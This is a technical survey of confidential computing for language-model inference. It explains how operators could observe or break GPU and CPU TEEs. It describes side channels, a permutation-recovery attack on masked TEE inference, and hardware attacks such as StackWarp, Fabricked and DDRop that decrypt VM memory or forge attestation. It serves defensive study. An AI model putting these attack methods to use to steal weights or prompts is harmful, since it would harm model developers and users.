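The CPU's hardware prevents devices, including the GPU, from reading a VM's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a *staging buffer* (NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer) in shared memory. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it in its own protected memory. Results return the same way.

The host can read the staging buffer, but the ciphertext attacks on AMD's memory encryption do not work there. The link uses AES-GCM, a form of AES that mixes a counter into the encryption of each message. The same data produces a different ciphertext each time, so the host cannot build a dictionary of repeated values. AES-GCM also adds a tag that lets the receiver detect any change to the message. If the host replays an old message, the tag check fails because the receiver's counter has advanced.

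The weights also pass through the VM's private memory on their way to the GPU. An operator who can break into the VM therefore doesn't need to attack the GPU.

### What protects GPU memory

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hopper does not encrypt the GPU's own memory. The firewall keeps the host's software out of this memory, and the memory chips are hard to tap because they are in the same package as the GPU. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model, and Gu and colleagues expect that trying to probe the memory would probably destroy the chip.

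It is less clear whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues say the B100 adds memory encryption, but they had no access to one in confidential mode. NVIDIA's white paper mentions keys for GPU memory only in passing. Asad and Grunseid say the data is encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of encrypted paths includes only the link to the CPU, the command channel and the links between GPUs. Memory encryption matters mainly for physical attacks, because the firewall blocks the host's software with or without it.

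Large models run on several GPUs, which exchange activations over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic, but Hopper GPUs leave it unencrypted for performance, so an operator who managed to tap the connection could read the activations.

Nertney and Mandakolathur also list protection against interposers on the CPU's memory among NVIDIA's goals. NVIDIA can't provide this protection itself because the CPU encrypts that memory, and both Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their threat models.

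### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, did the most detailed independent analysis of the traffic. They intercepted the driver's communication with an H100 and examined the staging buffers from the host's side. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but not the headers, which include a sequence number and a length. The host can therefore see when the driver issues commands and, for longer ones, often infer the type. The host can also change the unencrypted queue positions, which might make the GPU skip or repeat a command.

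The team also timed 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Timing can therefore be used to tell large transfers from small ones, but not to determine their exact size.

The controlled channel has no direct equivalent on the GPU, because the driver in the VM manages the GPU's page tables. When a GPU program causes a page fault, the GPU encrypts the details before sending them to the driver, and the host sees only that a counter has changed. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because such faults are rare. They would be more common if a model were too large for the GPU's memory and the driver kept moving pages in and out.

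The team did not recover any prompts or weights this way. They could not examine the path that carries most of the user's data, because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed, and they rated its security as unknown. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences.

The design may also let the host learn how many tokens are in prompts and replies. If the VM sends a prompt to the GPU as a list of four-byte token numbers, a 300-token prompt takes up 1,200 bytes. AES-GCM doesn't change the length, so the host could work out the number of tokens from the staging buffer. While the model writes its reply, the GPU returns the chosen token after every step, and the host could count these transfers, though on a busy server one transfer may carry tokens for several users. The operator can already estimate the length of a message from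 the encrypted network traffic, so these observations would make that estimate more precise without revealing the text.

Power consumption may also leak information to the operator, who supplies the electricity and can measure how much the GPU uses. Asad and Grunseid found that a B200 used the same amount of energy or slightly less in confidential mode, because the GPU spent more time waiting for data. Power therefore still depends on how busy the GPU is, but they did not test whether it reveals anything about the prompt.

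| What the host can observe | Evidence | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Command headers | Measured on a confidential H100 | When the driver issues commands, and the type of some |
| Duration of control transfers | Measured on a confidential H100 | Whether a transfer is small or large |
| Counter of GPU page faults | Observed on a confidential H100 | When a fault occurs |
| Amount and direction of data in staging buffers | Inferred from the design | Number of tokens in prompts and replies |
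| Power consumption | Inferred; no test of prompt recovery in these studies | How busy the GPU is |
| Tokeniser on the CPU | Demonstrated in a TDX guest without a GPU | Text of the prompt |

*PAGE404* (2026) assumes a different attacker, a spy program on another partition of the victim's GPU. The spy measures delays that occur when the GPU moves memory pages to and from the CPU. From these delays, it could identify workloads with about 90% accuracy and estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. In the confidential modes that the white paper describes, each VM has its GPUs to itself, so the spy could not share one with the victim. The host would have to measure such delays from outside the GPU.

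*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) conjectured that known attacks on earlier GPUs might also work on the H100. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) still described side channels from attention, the KV cache and similar parts of a language model as an open research problem for TEEs.

### Letting the GPU into private memory

Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO are meant to make staging buffers unnecessary. The VM attests the GPU, then gives it direct access to private memory, which requires trusting the GPU more than before. Hardware encrypts the link between the CPU and the GPU. The host would no longer have a buffer in its own memory to watch, but an operator with equipment on the link could presumably still measure how much data passes and when.

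Direct access requires support from both the CPU and the GPU, which on NVIDIA's side means Blackwell. The August 2025 white paper describes direct access as a future alternative, and NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 list the B200's single-GPU mode as generally available with a staging buffer. Gu and colleagues note that driver version 590 still supported only staging buffers and that the first parts of Linux's support for direct access arrived in Linux 6.19, in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid's tests, published in June 2026, also used staging buffers, with newer versions of the driver and Linux.

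### Masking data for an untrusted GPU

Before confidential GPUs were available, researchers looked for ways to use ordinary GPUs safely. Early designs ran only the most sensitive layers in a TEE. Later designs used a small TEE to control the computation and sent the heavy multiplication to the GPU in disguised form. Both approaches are still relevant to phones and older GPUs without a confidential mode.

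The disguise can be a *mask*, a list of random numbers that the TEE adds to the activations. Suppose the activations are 3 and 5 and the weights are 2 and 4, so the correct result is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. If the mask is 10 and 20, the TEE sends 13 and 25 to the GPU, which computes 13 × 2 + 25 × 4 = 126. The TEE then subtracts the mask's contribution, 10 × 2 + 20 × 4 = 100, and gets 26.

The difficulty is that computing the 100 takes as much work as computing the 26. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured this cost for LLaMA-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. A fresh mask took 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. Designers can avoid this by preparing a few masks and their contributions in advance. For each request, the TEE multiplies the stored masks by new random numbers and adds them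 up:

*m* = *α*₁*n*₁ + *α*₂*n*₂ + … + *α*ₖ*n*ₖ

Here, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the stored masks and *α*₁ to *α*ₖ are the random numbers. The contributions combine in the same way, so the TEE never has to multiply by the full weight matrix. With ten stored masks, the time falls to 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

Saini and colleagues attacked this shortcut in a design based on TransLinkGuard, which protects a developer's weights on a customer's machine. The GPU holds the weights in a secretly shuffled order. The TEE masks the activations and shuffles them to match, so the GPU can compute with the weights without access to their order. The attacker controls everything outside the TEE and can choose the activations that go into it.

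Suppose, for example, that each list has three numbers and the TEE has only one stored mask, which after shuffling is (1, 2, 4). The attacker submits zeros and gets back (3, 6, 12), which is the mask alone. Every mask must therefore have the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The attacker then submits (1, 0, 0) and gets (5, 11, 20). Only subtracting 1 from the second number restores the ratio, giving (5, 10, 20), so the TEE must have moved the first entry to second place.

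With ten stored masks, the attacker needs only eleven or twelve samples to learn all the combinations. The lists have 14,336 entries, but every mask lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace. The attacker computes a filter that removes anything in this subspace. Then, for each position, they submit a list with a single 1 in that position and see where the 1 ends up. Once they know the shuffle, they can put the GPU's copy of the weights back in order and go on to the next layer.

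The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. If all 32 layers took equally long, the whole model would take a little over three hours. Saini and colleagues report that the attack also scales to models with 405 billion weights. They ran it on simulations of the protocols, not on a product in use.

Storing more masks helps little, because the attacker needs only one more sample for each added mask. A TEE with 128 megabytes of memory can hold at most about 56 masks per layer in this model. Fresh masks would stop the attack, but the model would then take 187 seconds instead of 3.6 to produce the first token of a reply to a 128-token prompt.

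The same flaw defeats a method for checking that the GPU's results are correct. In the Soter system, the TEE mixes test inputs with known answers into the real data. These test inputs are also combinations of ten stored lists, so the attacker can recognise them, return the correct answers for them and falsify the other results.

The attack does not work on a fully confidential GPU. The GPU decrypts and multiplies the data inside its protected memory, so the host cannot see masked activations or submit its own. The link's encryption, AES-GCM, also lacks the flaw because it does not build ciphertexts by adding a few stored lists.

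### What the protection costs

Chrapek and colleagues measured Llama 2 on Intel processors and on an H100, and Asad and Grunseid measured newer models on B200s:

| Set-up | Loss of throughput |
|---|---:|
| Intel SGX, one processor | 4.8–6.2% |
| Intel TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% |
| Intel TDX, two processors | 12.1–23.8% |
| One H100 | 4.4–7.5% |
| One B200, tuned software | under 1% |
| Four or eight B200s, tuned software | about 1.5% or 3% |
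| One B200, standard software in a slow configuration | 35–39% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

The CPU figures compare a TEE with an unprotected machine without virtualisation, while the GPU figures compare two virtual machines. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, TDX on one processor reduces performance by only 3% to 7%. On the H100, the performance loss shrinks as the server handles more requests at once or longer prompts, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same on an H200. The low Blackwell figures come from a vendor, Confidential.ai, although NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead.

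On a single B200, most of the avoidable slowdown in confidential mode comes from communication with the CPU. The CPU normally submits a GPU program's many small pieces of work separately, and confidential mode increases the time per submission from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program with about 181 submissions per step, the step time rose from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the program recorded the whole step and submitted it at once, the step time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. Submitting the work together probably also leaves the host fewer events to observe.

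For small models, a CPU can be cheaper. At 2025 cloud prices, Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX machine when handling few requests at once. With 128 requests at once, the costs were equal. But the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 needed two CPUs and ran slower than one word every 200 milliseconds, which is roughly the speed at which people read.

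Chrapek and colleagues also consider CPU TEEs more secure than the H100, because CPUs encrypt their memory and the links between processors. But their comparison leaves out side channels. When the GPU does the embedding lookup and runs the layers in its own memory, the operator can't use page faults and cache probes to observe those steps, as it could if the model ran on the CPU.

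## Can the operator break the protection instead of watching from outside?

Yes. Between January and November 2026, researchers published attacks that let an operator decrypt a confidential VM's memory, change what the VM does, or make a fake VM pass attestation. Several need only software. AMD has released fixes for most of the software attacks, but AMD and Intel exclude attacks on the wiring between processor and memory from their threat models.

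For weights, such a failure is much worse than a side channel, which yields only fragments or would need decades to copy a whole model. An operator who can make the hardware decrypt the VM's memory can copy every weight exactly. An operator who can forge an attestation report can get the weights without attacking a running server, because the developer sends the decryption key to any VM that presents a valid report. A later patch does not protect weights the operator already has.

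### StackWarp: moving the stack pointer

A program keeps its local variables, and the addresses it has to return to, in an area of memory called the *stack*. A register called the stack pointer holds the current position. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, showed that the hypervisor can move a guest's stack pointer even though SEV-SNP encrypts the stack and hides the pointer. SEV-SNP's designers had assumed that these protections would keep the hypervisor from changing either one. Many processors run two threads on each core, so host code can share a core with the guest. From its own thread, the host changed a setting of the circuit that tracks the stack pointer, and this moved the guest's pointer.

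Suppose a program stores the result of a password check, 0 for "wrong", at address 800, and an unrelated 1 at address 808. If the program's pointer to the result is 8 too high, it reads the 1 and lets the visitor in. Encryption does not prevent this, because the VM is reading its own memory.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack bypassed the password checks of `sudo` and of OpenSSH, a program for remote login, and ran the attacker's code in the guest's kernel. Code in the kernel can read everything in the VM, including the weights. The attack also recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature.

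One fault is enough to expose an RSA key because of a common shortcut. The public key contains a number *N* = *p* × *q*, and the key is safe as long as nobody else knows *p* and *q*. To save time, programs compute half of the signature with *p* and half with *q*, then combine the halves. Suppose *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *N* = 55, the public exponent is 3 and the message is 2. The correct signature is 18, because 18³ = 5,832 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If a fault spoils only the half for 11, the program might output 8 instead. 8³ = 512 leaves a remainder of 17, which differs from the message by 17 − 2 = 15. Because the half for 5 was correct, this difference is a multiple of 5, and the greatest common divisor of 15 and 55 is the secret factor 5.

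### Fabricked: corrupting the ownership table at start-up

SEV-SNP relies on a table that records who owns each page of memory. The table is in ordinary memory, and the hypervisor can write to it until SEV-SNP starts. The AMD Secure Processor then fills it with safe values, including the entries that protect the table's own pages. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde diverted those writes, so the table kept the hypervisor's values.

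The writes pass through the Infinity Fabric, which connects the parts of an AMD processor and routes each request to memory or to a device. The boot firmware, the first software to run on the main processor cores, sets some of these routes because it is specific to the motherboard and its devices. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted. The firmware is supposed to have the routes locked when it finishes, but the Secure Processor never checked that they were. The team also found that the Secure Processor's memory requests followed the routes for devices first, which they had not expected from AMD's documentation.

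An operator who controls the table can overwrite a page that holds a VM's security settings. One setting is a debug switch that makes the Secure Processor decrypt the VM's memory for the hypervisor on request. The attestation report shows whether the switch is on, but the operator can turn it on after the user has checked the report. The page is encrypted, so whatever the operator writes there decrypts to random bits, and each attempt turns the switch on about half the time. In 1,006 trials, the attack needed 1.97 attempts on average and took 1.59 milliseconds. The VM cannot detect the failed attempts.

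In a second experiment, the team gave a malicious VM the launch digest of a harmless one. The Secure Processor signed a report with the false digest every time. A developer who checked that report would send the key to a program the operator had written.

Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and the details became public in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers point out that cloud providers have to learn of such a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the patch, even though the provider may be the attacker in this threat model.

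AMD's fix did not end attacks on the start-up process. *RMPocalypse*, an earlier attack from 2025, had corrupted the same table by another method. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, redirected the Secure Processor's requests by changing the addresses of devices inside the chip. *Mior* (2026) also redirects these requests, but to a device that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team used a graphics card because they believe the Secure Processor reads values back to check them, and the card could return those values. Mior read and changed the VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts, with ciphertext hiding switched on.

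These attacks all work because the Secure Processor, though trustworthy, reaches memory through connections that untrusted software helps to configure. Each fix blocks one way to misconfigure those connections, and nobody outside AMD can say how many remain.

### Extracting the attestation seed on EPYC Milan

Customers can refuse machines that lack a fix, because the attestation report includes firmware version numbers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the minimum version to require on each processor for Fabricked, and its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives the minimum for StackWarp. This check works only if old firmware cannot sign a report that claims a newer version.

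AMD meant to guarantee that with a chain of hashes. Simplified to one piece of firmware, each version *v* has its own secret *k*(*v*), and

*k*(*v* − 1) = Hash(*k*(*v*)).

Firmware version 10 receives *k*(10). It can hash this to get *k*(9), but it cannot reverse the hash to get *k*(11), so it cannot sign as version 11. The chain starts at *k*(255), the root seed, which is fused into the chip. Anyone who has the root seed can compute every other secret and sign as any version.

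Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an EPYC 7413, a Milan processor, using only software. They used a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details to run their own code on the Secure Processor under old firmware. AMD had protected the fuses that hold sensitive values against reading but not properly against writing, which allowed Shen and Qin to obtain the seed. The operator has the access this attack requires, because a server's owner can install older firmware.

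This undermines the fixes for other attacks on the same chip. An operator could leave a Milan server on firmware vulnerable to Fabricked and still produce reports that show the latest version. A firmware update cannot make the seed secret again. The demonstration covers only Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so a developer should be able to avoid the problem by accepting reports only from newer processors.

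### SKYFALL: data left in the cache

SKYFALL (CVE-2026-40671) reads data that the processor failed to clear away, without corrupting anything. The data for an address can be in any of several places in a small cache. To save time, the processor predicts the place from a short hash of the address and checks the full address afterwards. If the hash were the last digit, for example, addresses 5,127 and 9,847 would match. When the prediction is wrong, the processor briefly works with someone else's data before discarding the result, and the timing of its instructions can reveal that data.

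AMD had responded in 2025 to earlier attacks of this kind, which used the hashes of virtual addresses. *SKYFALL* showed that physical addresses and addresses internal to the processor have hashes too, and that an attacker can choose a virtual address whose hash matches one of them. It also found that when a hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, the processor has already loaded part of the VM's saved state into the cache, and AMD's clean-up does not remove it.

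The team, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a VM's register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they modified the test VM to pause at the right moment. According to The Hacker News, they say a real operator could stop the VM at that moment by single-stepping it with SEV-Step. SKYFALL yields far less data than debug mode, but a 32-byte key fits in four ordinary registers. If the model weights are on the encrypted disk, the operator can use the key to decrypt them.

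The table combines AMD's bulletins with information from the researchers, from the German research centre CISPA, where StackWarp originated, and from press reports:

| Attack | Public since | Processors | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Zen 1 to Zen 5 (SEV-SNP itself starts with Zen 3) | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Tested on Zen 5; the fixes also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
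| Seed extraction | May 2026 | Zen 3 (EPYC Milan) | Mitigations for the first flaw in 2021; a new bulletin in May 2026 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Tested on Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Firmware dated 12 August 2026; more planned for December |
| SKYFALL | November 2026 | EPYC server processors | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; firmware planned for November |

Every attack in the table is against AMD, but this is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered examining Intel's processors too but gave up because the corresponding checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes documentation and some of its firmware's source code, which made their work possible. Google's reviewers looked for ways to attack TDX through malicious boot firmware and found none, though they also complained about missing specifications and code. In November 2026,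 *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software.

### Listening to the memory wires

An operator with physical access to the machine can place an interposer between the processor and a memory module. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, did this with DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. According to SecurityWeek, the equipment costs under $1,000.

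The interposer is passive, and everything it records is encrypted. But the encryption is deterministic, so an observer can match repeated values, as CipherLeaks did. Hiding the ciphertext from the host's software does not prevent this, because the ciphertext still travels along the wires.

The most valuable secrets on those wires are attestation keys. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) reports that recent physical attacks extracted such keys from SGX, and that this also affects TDX. An SGX enclave signs the report that a TDX guest presents to outsiders, so someone who steals the enclave's key can sign a report for a VM that has no protection.

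The attack also affects confidential GPUs, even though the interposer isn't connected to them, because the GPU's verifier runs inside the VM. If the operator can forge the VM's attestation, a fake VM can skip the GPU check and report that it has a protected GPU. The developer would then send the key for the weights to a machine whose memory the operator can read.

### Making writes disappear

Memory encryption on these servers has another weakness, which does not depend on repeated ciphertext. It lacks what cryptographers call *freshness*, so the processor cannot check whether the data it reads is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no dates or page numbers. If someone prevents a new entry, the old one remains and still looks genuine. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack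 Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the designers left freshness out so that encryption could cover the large memory of a cloud server.

An earlier interposer, Battering RAM, exploited the gap on older DDR4 memory by making two addresses refer to the same place. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, reports that the interposer cost under $50. Battering RAM could read and write an SGX enclave's memory and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. Its method does not work on DDR5, but DDRop's does because it discards selected writes instead. If a memory location holds 5 and the program writes 8, DDRop can discard that write. The program later reads 5, which decrypts correctly, and nothing reports an error.

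On TDX, a lost write can give the attacker access to all of the machine's memory. When a guest's nested page table needs a new page, the TDX module first clears that page. DDRop discards the writes that clear the page, so it keeps old contents that the attacker prepared, and the processor treats them as a page table. A VM that the attacker owns can then reach any physical address, including other VMs' memory.

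De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to turn on another VM's debug switch. As with Fabricked, each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They copied the VM's memory in plain text and then restored the original data, so the VM kept running and its attestation looked normal. The attack worked in TDX's default mode. A stricter mode with cryptographic integrity checks prevents an attacker from tampering with another VM's memory.

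The stricter mode does not stop the other attack the researchers demonstrated. The attacker launches a VM with any software they like and replaces its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The integrity checks pass because the VM uses the attacker's own encryption key. Intel's software then issues a valid report for the false measurement. This may be the more dangerous attack for a developer of model weights, because the operator doesn't need access to a VM that already holds them.

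DDRop also works against SEV-SNP, but the forged reports are a result for TDX only.

### Does "out of scope" answer the customer?

AMD and Intel both continued to treat physical attacks as out of scope after TEE.fail. AMD had argued that such attacks are difficult, but DDRop weakens that argument. Its parts cost $159 per set when the team built ten, excluding research and labour. Installation takes minutes, and the operator can then carry out the rest of the attack in software, without further physical access. The research was surely expensive, but the team has released its designs, so other attackers do not have to repeat it.

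The exclusion is also less strict in practice than it sounds. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD called it out of scope but still released fixes in December 2025 as an additional defence. Firmware flaws are easy to repair, but deterministic encryption and missing freshness are part of the hardware's design, and a firmware update is unlikely to be a practical way to change them.

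The vendors' answer is defensible for customers of a large cloud provider. These customers mostly fear a compromised hypervisor or a curious administrator, and Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more in reputation than it could gain. But not everyone who can reach a server shares the provider's concern for its reputation. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians and contractors with access to the racks, people who handle the hardware on its way to the data centre, and law enforcement that compels access.

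A developer who installs a model in a customer's own data centre can't rely on physical security to protect the hardware. The customer owns the building, has as much time as it wants, and has a reason to copy the weights, so nobody guards the hardware for the developer.

### Where is the machine?

A remote user cannot normally tell which of these situations applies, because attestation identifies the processor and the software but not their location. An operator can claim to run a service in a well-guarded data centre while running it in an office with an interposer attached, and the attestation report will look the same.

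The operator can also attack the network connection, which requires neither an interposer nor a flaw in the processor. A user needs evidence that a genuine TEE is running the right program and that their encrypted connection ends inside that TEE. In a *relay attack*, the attacker's machine sits between the user and a genuine TEE elsewhere. It obtains a report from that TEE and passes it to the user as its own. The user checks the report, finds nothing wrong and sends the secrets to the attacker. Binding the report to the connection's key is meant to prevent this, but the binding can be faulty. A relay flaw in attested connections became public in July 2026 as CVE-2026-33697.

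Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at Flashbots, propose adding evidence of where the machine is located. Their Proof of Cloud uses a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a component that records which software a machine started and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its data centres. The user then checks two signed statements, one that depends on Intel's keys and another on the provider's.

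Two valid statements do not prove that both came from the same machine, since an operator could take the Intel statement from a machine in the office and the TPM statement from a rented machine in the cloud. The design therefore compares the start-up measurements in both, and a program inside the VM links them, so that they have to come from the same physical machine. The team built a prototype for TDX on servers rented from Google Cloud and formally proved that the link holds even if the host's software is malicious. The design does not yet work on SEV-SNP, which measures a VM only at launch and lacks the registers that TDX uses to record what the VM loads later.

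The protection also depends on how the user rents the machine. A user who rents a whole server can also check the hypervisor. In an ordinary confidential VM, the TPM is virtual, and its security depends on the provider's hypervisor. If that security fails, the user still has ordinary attestation but loses the evidence of location.

Proof of Cloud would help someone who uses a small AI company's service and wants to verify that it runs in Google's data centre, where the company's staff cannot attach an interposer. It does not protect against Google itself, because its design requires trusting the data centre's owner. In a customer's own data centre, the customer would have to provide the certificate, so the developer would be trusting the party that might want the weights.

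## Which defences stop the leaks, and what do they cost?

Data-oblivious code stops page and cache leaks on existing processors, because the operator sees the same memory accesses whatever the secret is. Its overhead is tolerable for the two steps that expose a prompt most directly, the tokeniser and the embedding lookup. Hardware changes could protect whole programs without requiring them to be rewritten, but most are still proposals. Detection catches clumsy attacks but may miss careful ones. None of these defences helps against an operator who can break the TEE's isolation.

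### Reading every entry

Suppose a table holds the values 40, 70, 20 and 90 at positions 0 to 3, and the secret position is 2. An ordinary lookup goes straight to position 2. An oblivious lookup reads all four entries and multiplies each by a flag, which is 1 at the secret position and 0 elsewhere:

0 × 40 + 0 × 70 + 1 × 20 + 0 × 90 = 20

In a *linear scan*, the program reads the same addresses in the same order for every secret, so the operator can't learn the secret from page faults or cache timing. The program has to use arithmetic or a special selection instruction to compute the flag that marks the matching entry, because an ordinary branch would send it down a different path at that entry.

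A scan can still leak through ciphertext if the program writes its running total to memory after each entry. The totals here are 0, 0, 20 and 20, so a hypervisor that can read the ciphertext sees it change at the third entry. Keeping the total in a register until the scan ends avoids those writes.

The cost of a scan grows in proportion to the table. With Llama 3.2's vocabulary, every lookup would read 128,256 entries to find one.

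### Oblivious RAM

*Oblivious RAM* avoids reading the whole table by moving entries to new places after each use. Umar, Marathe and colleagues tested two versions in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (2025). The simpler one, Path ORAM, stores the entries in a binary tree whose nodes, called buckets, each hold up to four entries. A separate list, the position map, assigns every entry to a leaf at the bottom of the tree. The entry is always on the path from the root to that leaf, or in a small temporary store called the stash.

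To read an entry, the program looks up the entry's leaf and copies all the buckets on the path to that leaf into the stash. It reads the entry and assigns it to a new random leaf. Then it writes the path back, placing each entry as far down as that entry's own leaf allows. The next lookup of the same entry follows a new random path, so the host can't tell it from a lookup of a different entry.

A tree with 16 levels has 65,535 buckets, but a lookup reads only 16 of them, or 64 entries. Doubling the size of the table doubles the work of a scan, but it adds only one level to the tree and four entries to each lookup. The work of a lookup therefore grows logarithmically with the size of the table.

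The full overhead is higher because the program must also hide how it uses the position map and the stash. It scans the whole stash and keeps a large position map in a separate, smaller oblivious RAM. The second version, Circuit ORAM, puts only the requested entry in the stash. This allows the stash to be 15 times smaller but requires fetching two extra paths. In tests on recommendation models, both versions more than tripled the memory needed.

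### A compiler that hides page accesses

In *Preventing Page Faults from Telling Your Secrets*, Shinde, Chua and colleagues describe a compiler extension that makes page accesses uniform, so programmers don't have to rewrite every lookup by hand. The technique is called *deterministic multiplexing*. The programmer marks the secret and the code that handles it. At each step, the compiled program copies all the code that could run next onto one temporary page, and all the data that code might need onto another. It then runs the right piece of code from the temporary page. In the four-bit example, the program would copy the functions for both 1 and 0 every time, so the host could not see which one ran.

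This defence slowed ten cryptographic routines by an average factor of 705. The true average is higher, because the team stopped the two slowest routines after ten hours. By then one of them, the modular exponentiation used in RSA, had taken 4,000 times as long as normal. The other eight routines took between about 2 and 32 times as long. Copying accounted for about three quarters of the overhead.

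Most of the overhead disappeared when developers helped the compiler. Moving the AES tables to the start of a page made them fit on two pages instead of three. For modular exponentiation, arranging the functions so that every path through the code moved between pages in the same order removed the need to copy anything and cut the overhead to 3.67%. The highest remaining overhead was 29.22%, for the EdDSA signing code, which now always performs the addition and then keeps or discards the result.

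Seven routines ran faster than the originals because they used fewer pages. Shinde and colleagues report an average speed-up of 2.7%, but the ten results in their table average 1.1%.

The technique hides only page numbers, so a cache attack could still reveal which part of the temporary page the program used. The technique also requires the alternative paths through a program to be about equally long. Cryptographic code often meets this condition, but FreeType, Hunspell and libjpeg did not, and making their paths equal would have slowed them unacceptably even without the defence's own overhead. A tokeniser searches a hash table much as Hunspell does, so it would probably have the same problem.

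### Hiding the tokeniser's lookups

Hornetz and colleagues protected the tokeniser by replacing its hash table with an existing data-oblivious one. The messaging app Signal uses similar structures to find a user's contacts.

Every key in the oblivious table must have the same size. The longest token in Llama 3.2's vocabulary takes 128 bytes, but most are far shorter, and smaller keys save memory. A limit of 32 bytes excludes 3,976 vocabulary entries, which account for only 0.0018% of the tokens in a collection of over 100 million. A limit of 8 bytes would exclude about 10% of the tokens in that collection. Very short keys also make the tokeniser do more lookups and merges, which cancels part of the gain.

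The oblivious lookups took 52 to 369 times as long as ordinary ones, but still only microseconds per token. At 5 microseconds, for example, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need 5 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time the model takes to process it. The benchmark ran on a desktop processor, so the overhead inside a TDX guest may differ. The table hides only which entry the tokeniser uses, and the number of lookups can still depend on the text.

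A service could instead run the tokeniser on the user's device, as Umar and colleagues assume in their work on language models. The server would then receive and return token numbers, so its operator would have no tokeniser to observe, but the embedding lookup would still leak.

### Computing an embedding instead of looking it up

Umar and colleagues compared linear scans and oblivious RAM with a third method, *deep hash embedding*, which has no table. It puts the token number *x* through many formulas of the form

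*y* = ((*ax* + *b*) mod *p*) mod *m*,

where "mod" means the remainder after division and each formula has its own constants. If *x* = 7, *a* = 3, *b* = 5, *p* = 11 and *m* = 10, then 3 × 7 + 5 = 26, the remainder after division by 11 is 4, and *y* = 4. A small neural network turns the list of results into the embedding. The multiplications follow the same order for every token, so the memory accesses reveal nothing about *x*.

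They tested all the methods on GPT-2 medium, an older language model with 355 million weights, inside an SGX enclave. The prompt had 256 tokens:

| Method | Time to process the prompt | Time per reply token |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary table, unprotected | 183.7 ms | 37.2 ms |
| Linear scan | 534.7 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 ms | 51.5 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 ms | 38.6 ms |
| Deep hash embedding | 190.0 ms | 38.9 ms |

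Path ORAM processed the prompt much more slowly than a scan of the whole table did, even though its work per lookup grows only logarithmically with the table's size. It has to finish rearranging its tree after one lookup before it can start the next, so it cannot process the prompt's 256 tokens in parallel. Deep hash embedding can process them in parallel, and it added only 3.4% to the prompt's processing time.

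However, deep hash embedding changes the model. The team had to retrain all of GPT-2's weights, not just the embedding step, and the retrained model was slightly worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token, rose from 14.6 to 15.0. Circuit ORAM keeps the original embeddings, so it suits a developer who wants to serve an existing model unchanged.

The program must also choose the reply's next token without revealing it. If it always picks the token with the highest score, it can do this by scanning all the scores, which added less than 0.4% to the total time. The remaining layers of a dense model already use memory in a fixed order. Protecting a dense model on a CPU may therefore add only a few percent to the running time, although the percentages could differ for current models, which are far larger than GPT-2.

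### Models that skip weights

Servers that skip inactive neurons are harder to protect because the skipping itself creates the leak that SparSEEty exploits. Jo and colleagues discuss three remedies but did not measure them.

The simplest defence is to stop skipping neurons. The server then reads every neuron's weights for every token (a linear scan), which loses a speed-up of up to two times.

A developer could also shuffle the neurons' weights within the model file and encrypt the disk, so that the host can't tell which neuron is on which page. This adds little overhead, but the order stays the same between requests, so an operator who can send prompts to the service can work it out by watching which pages known prompts use.

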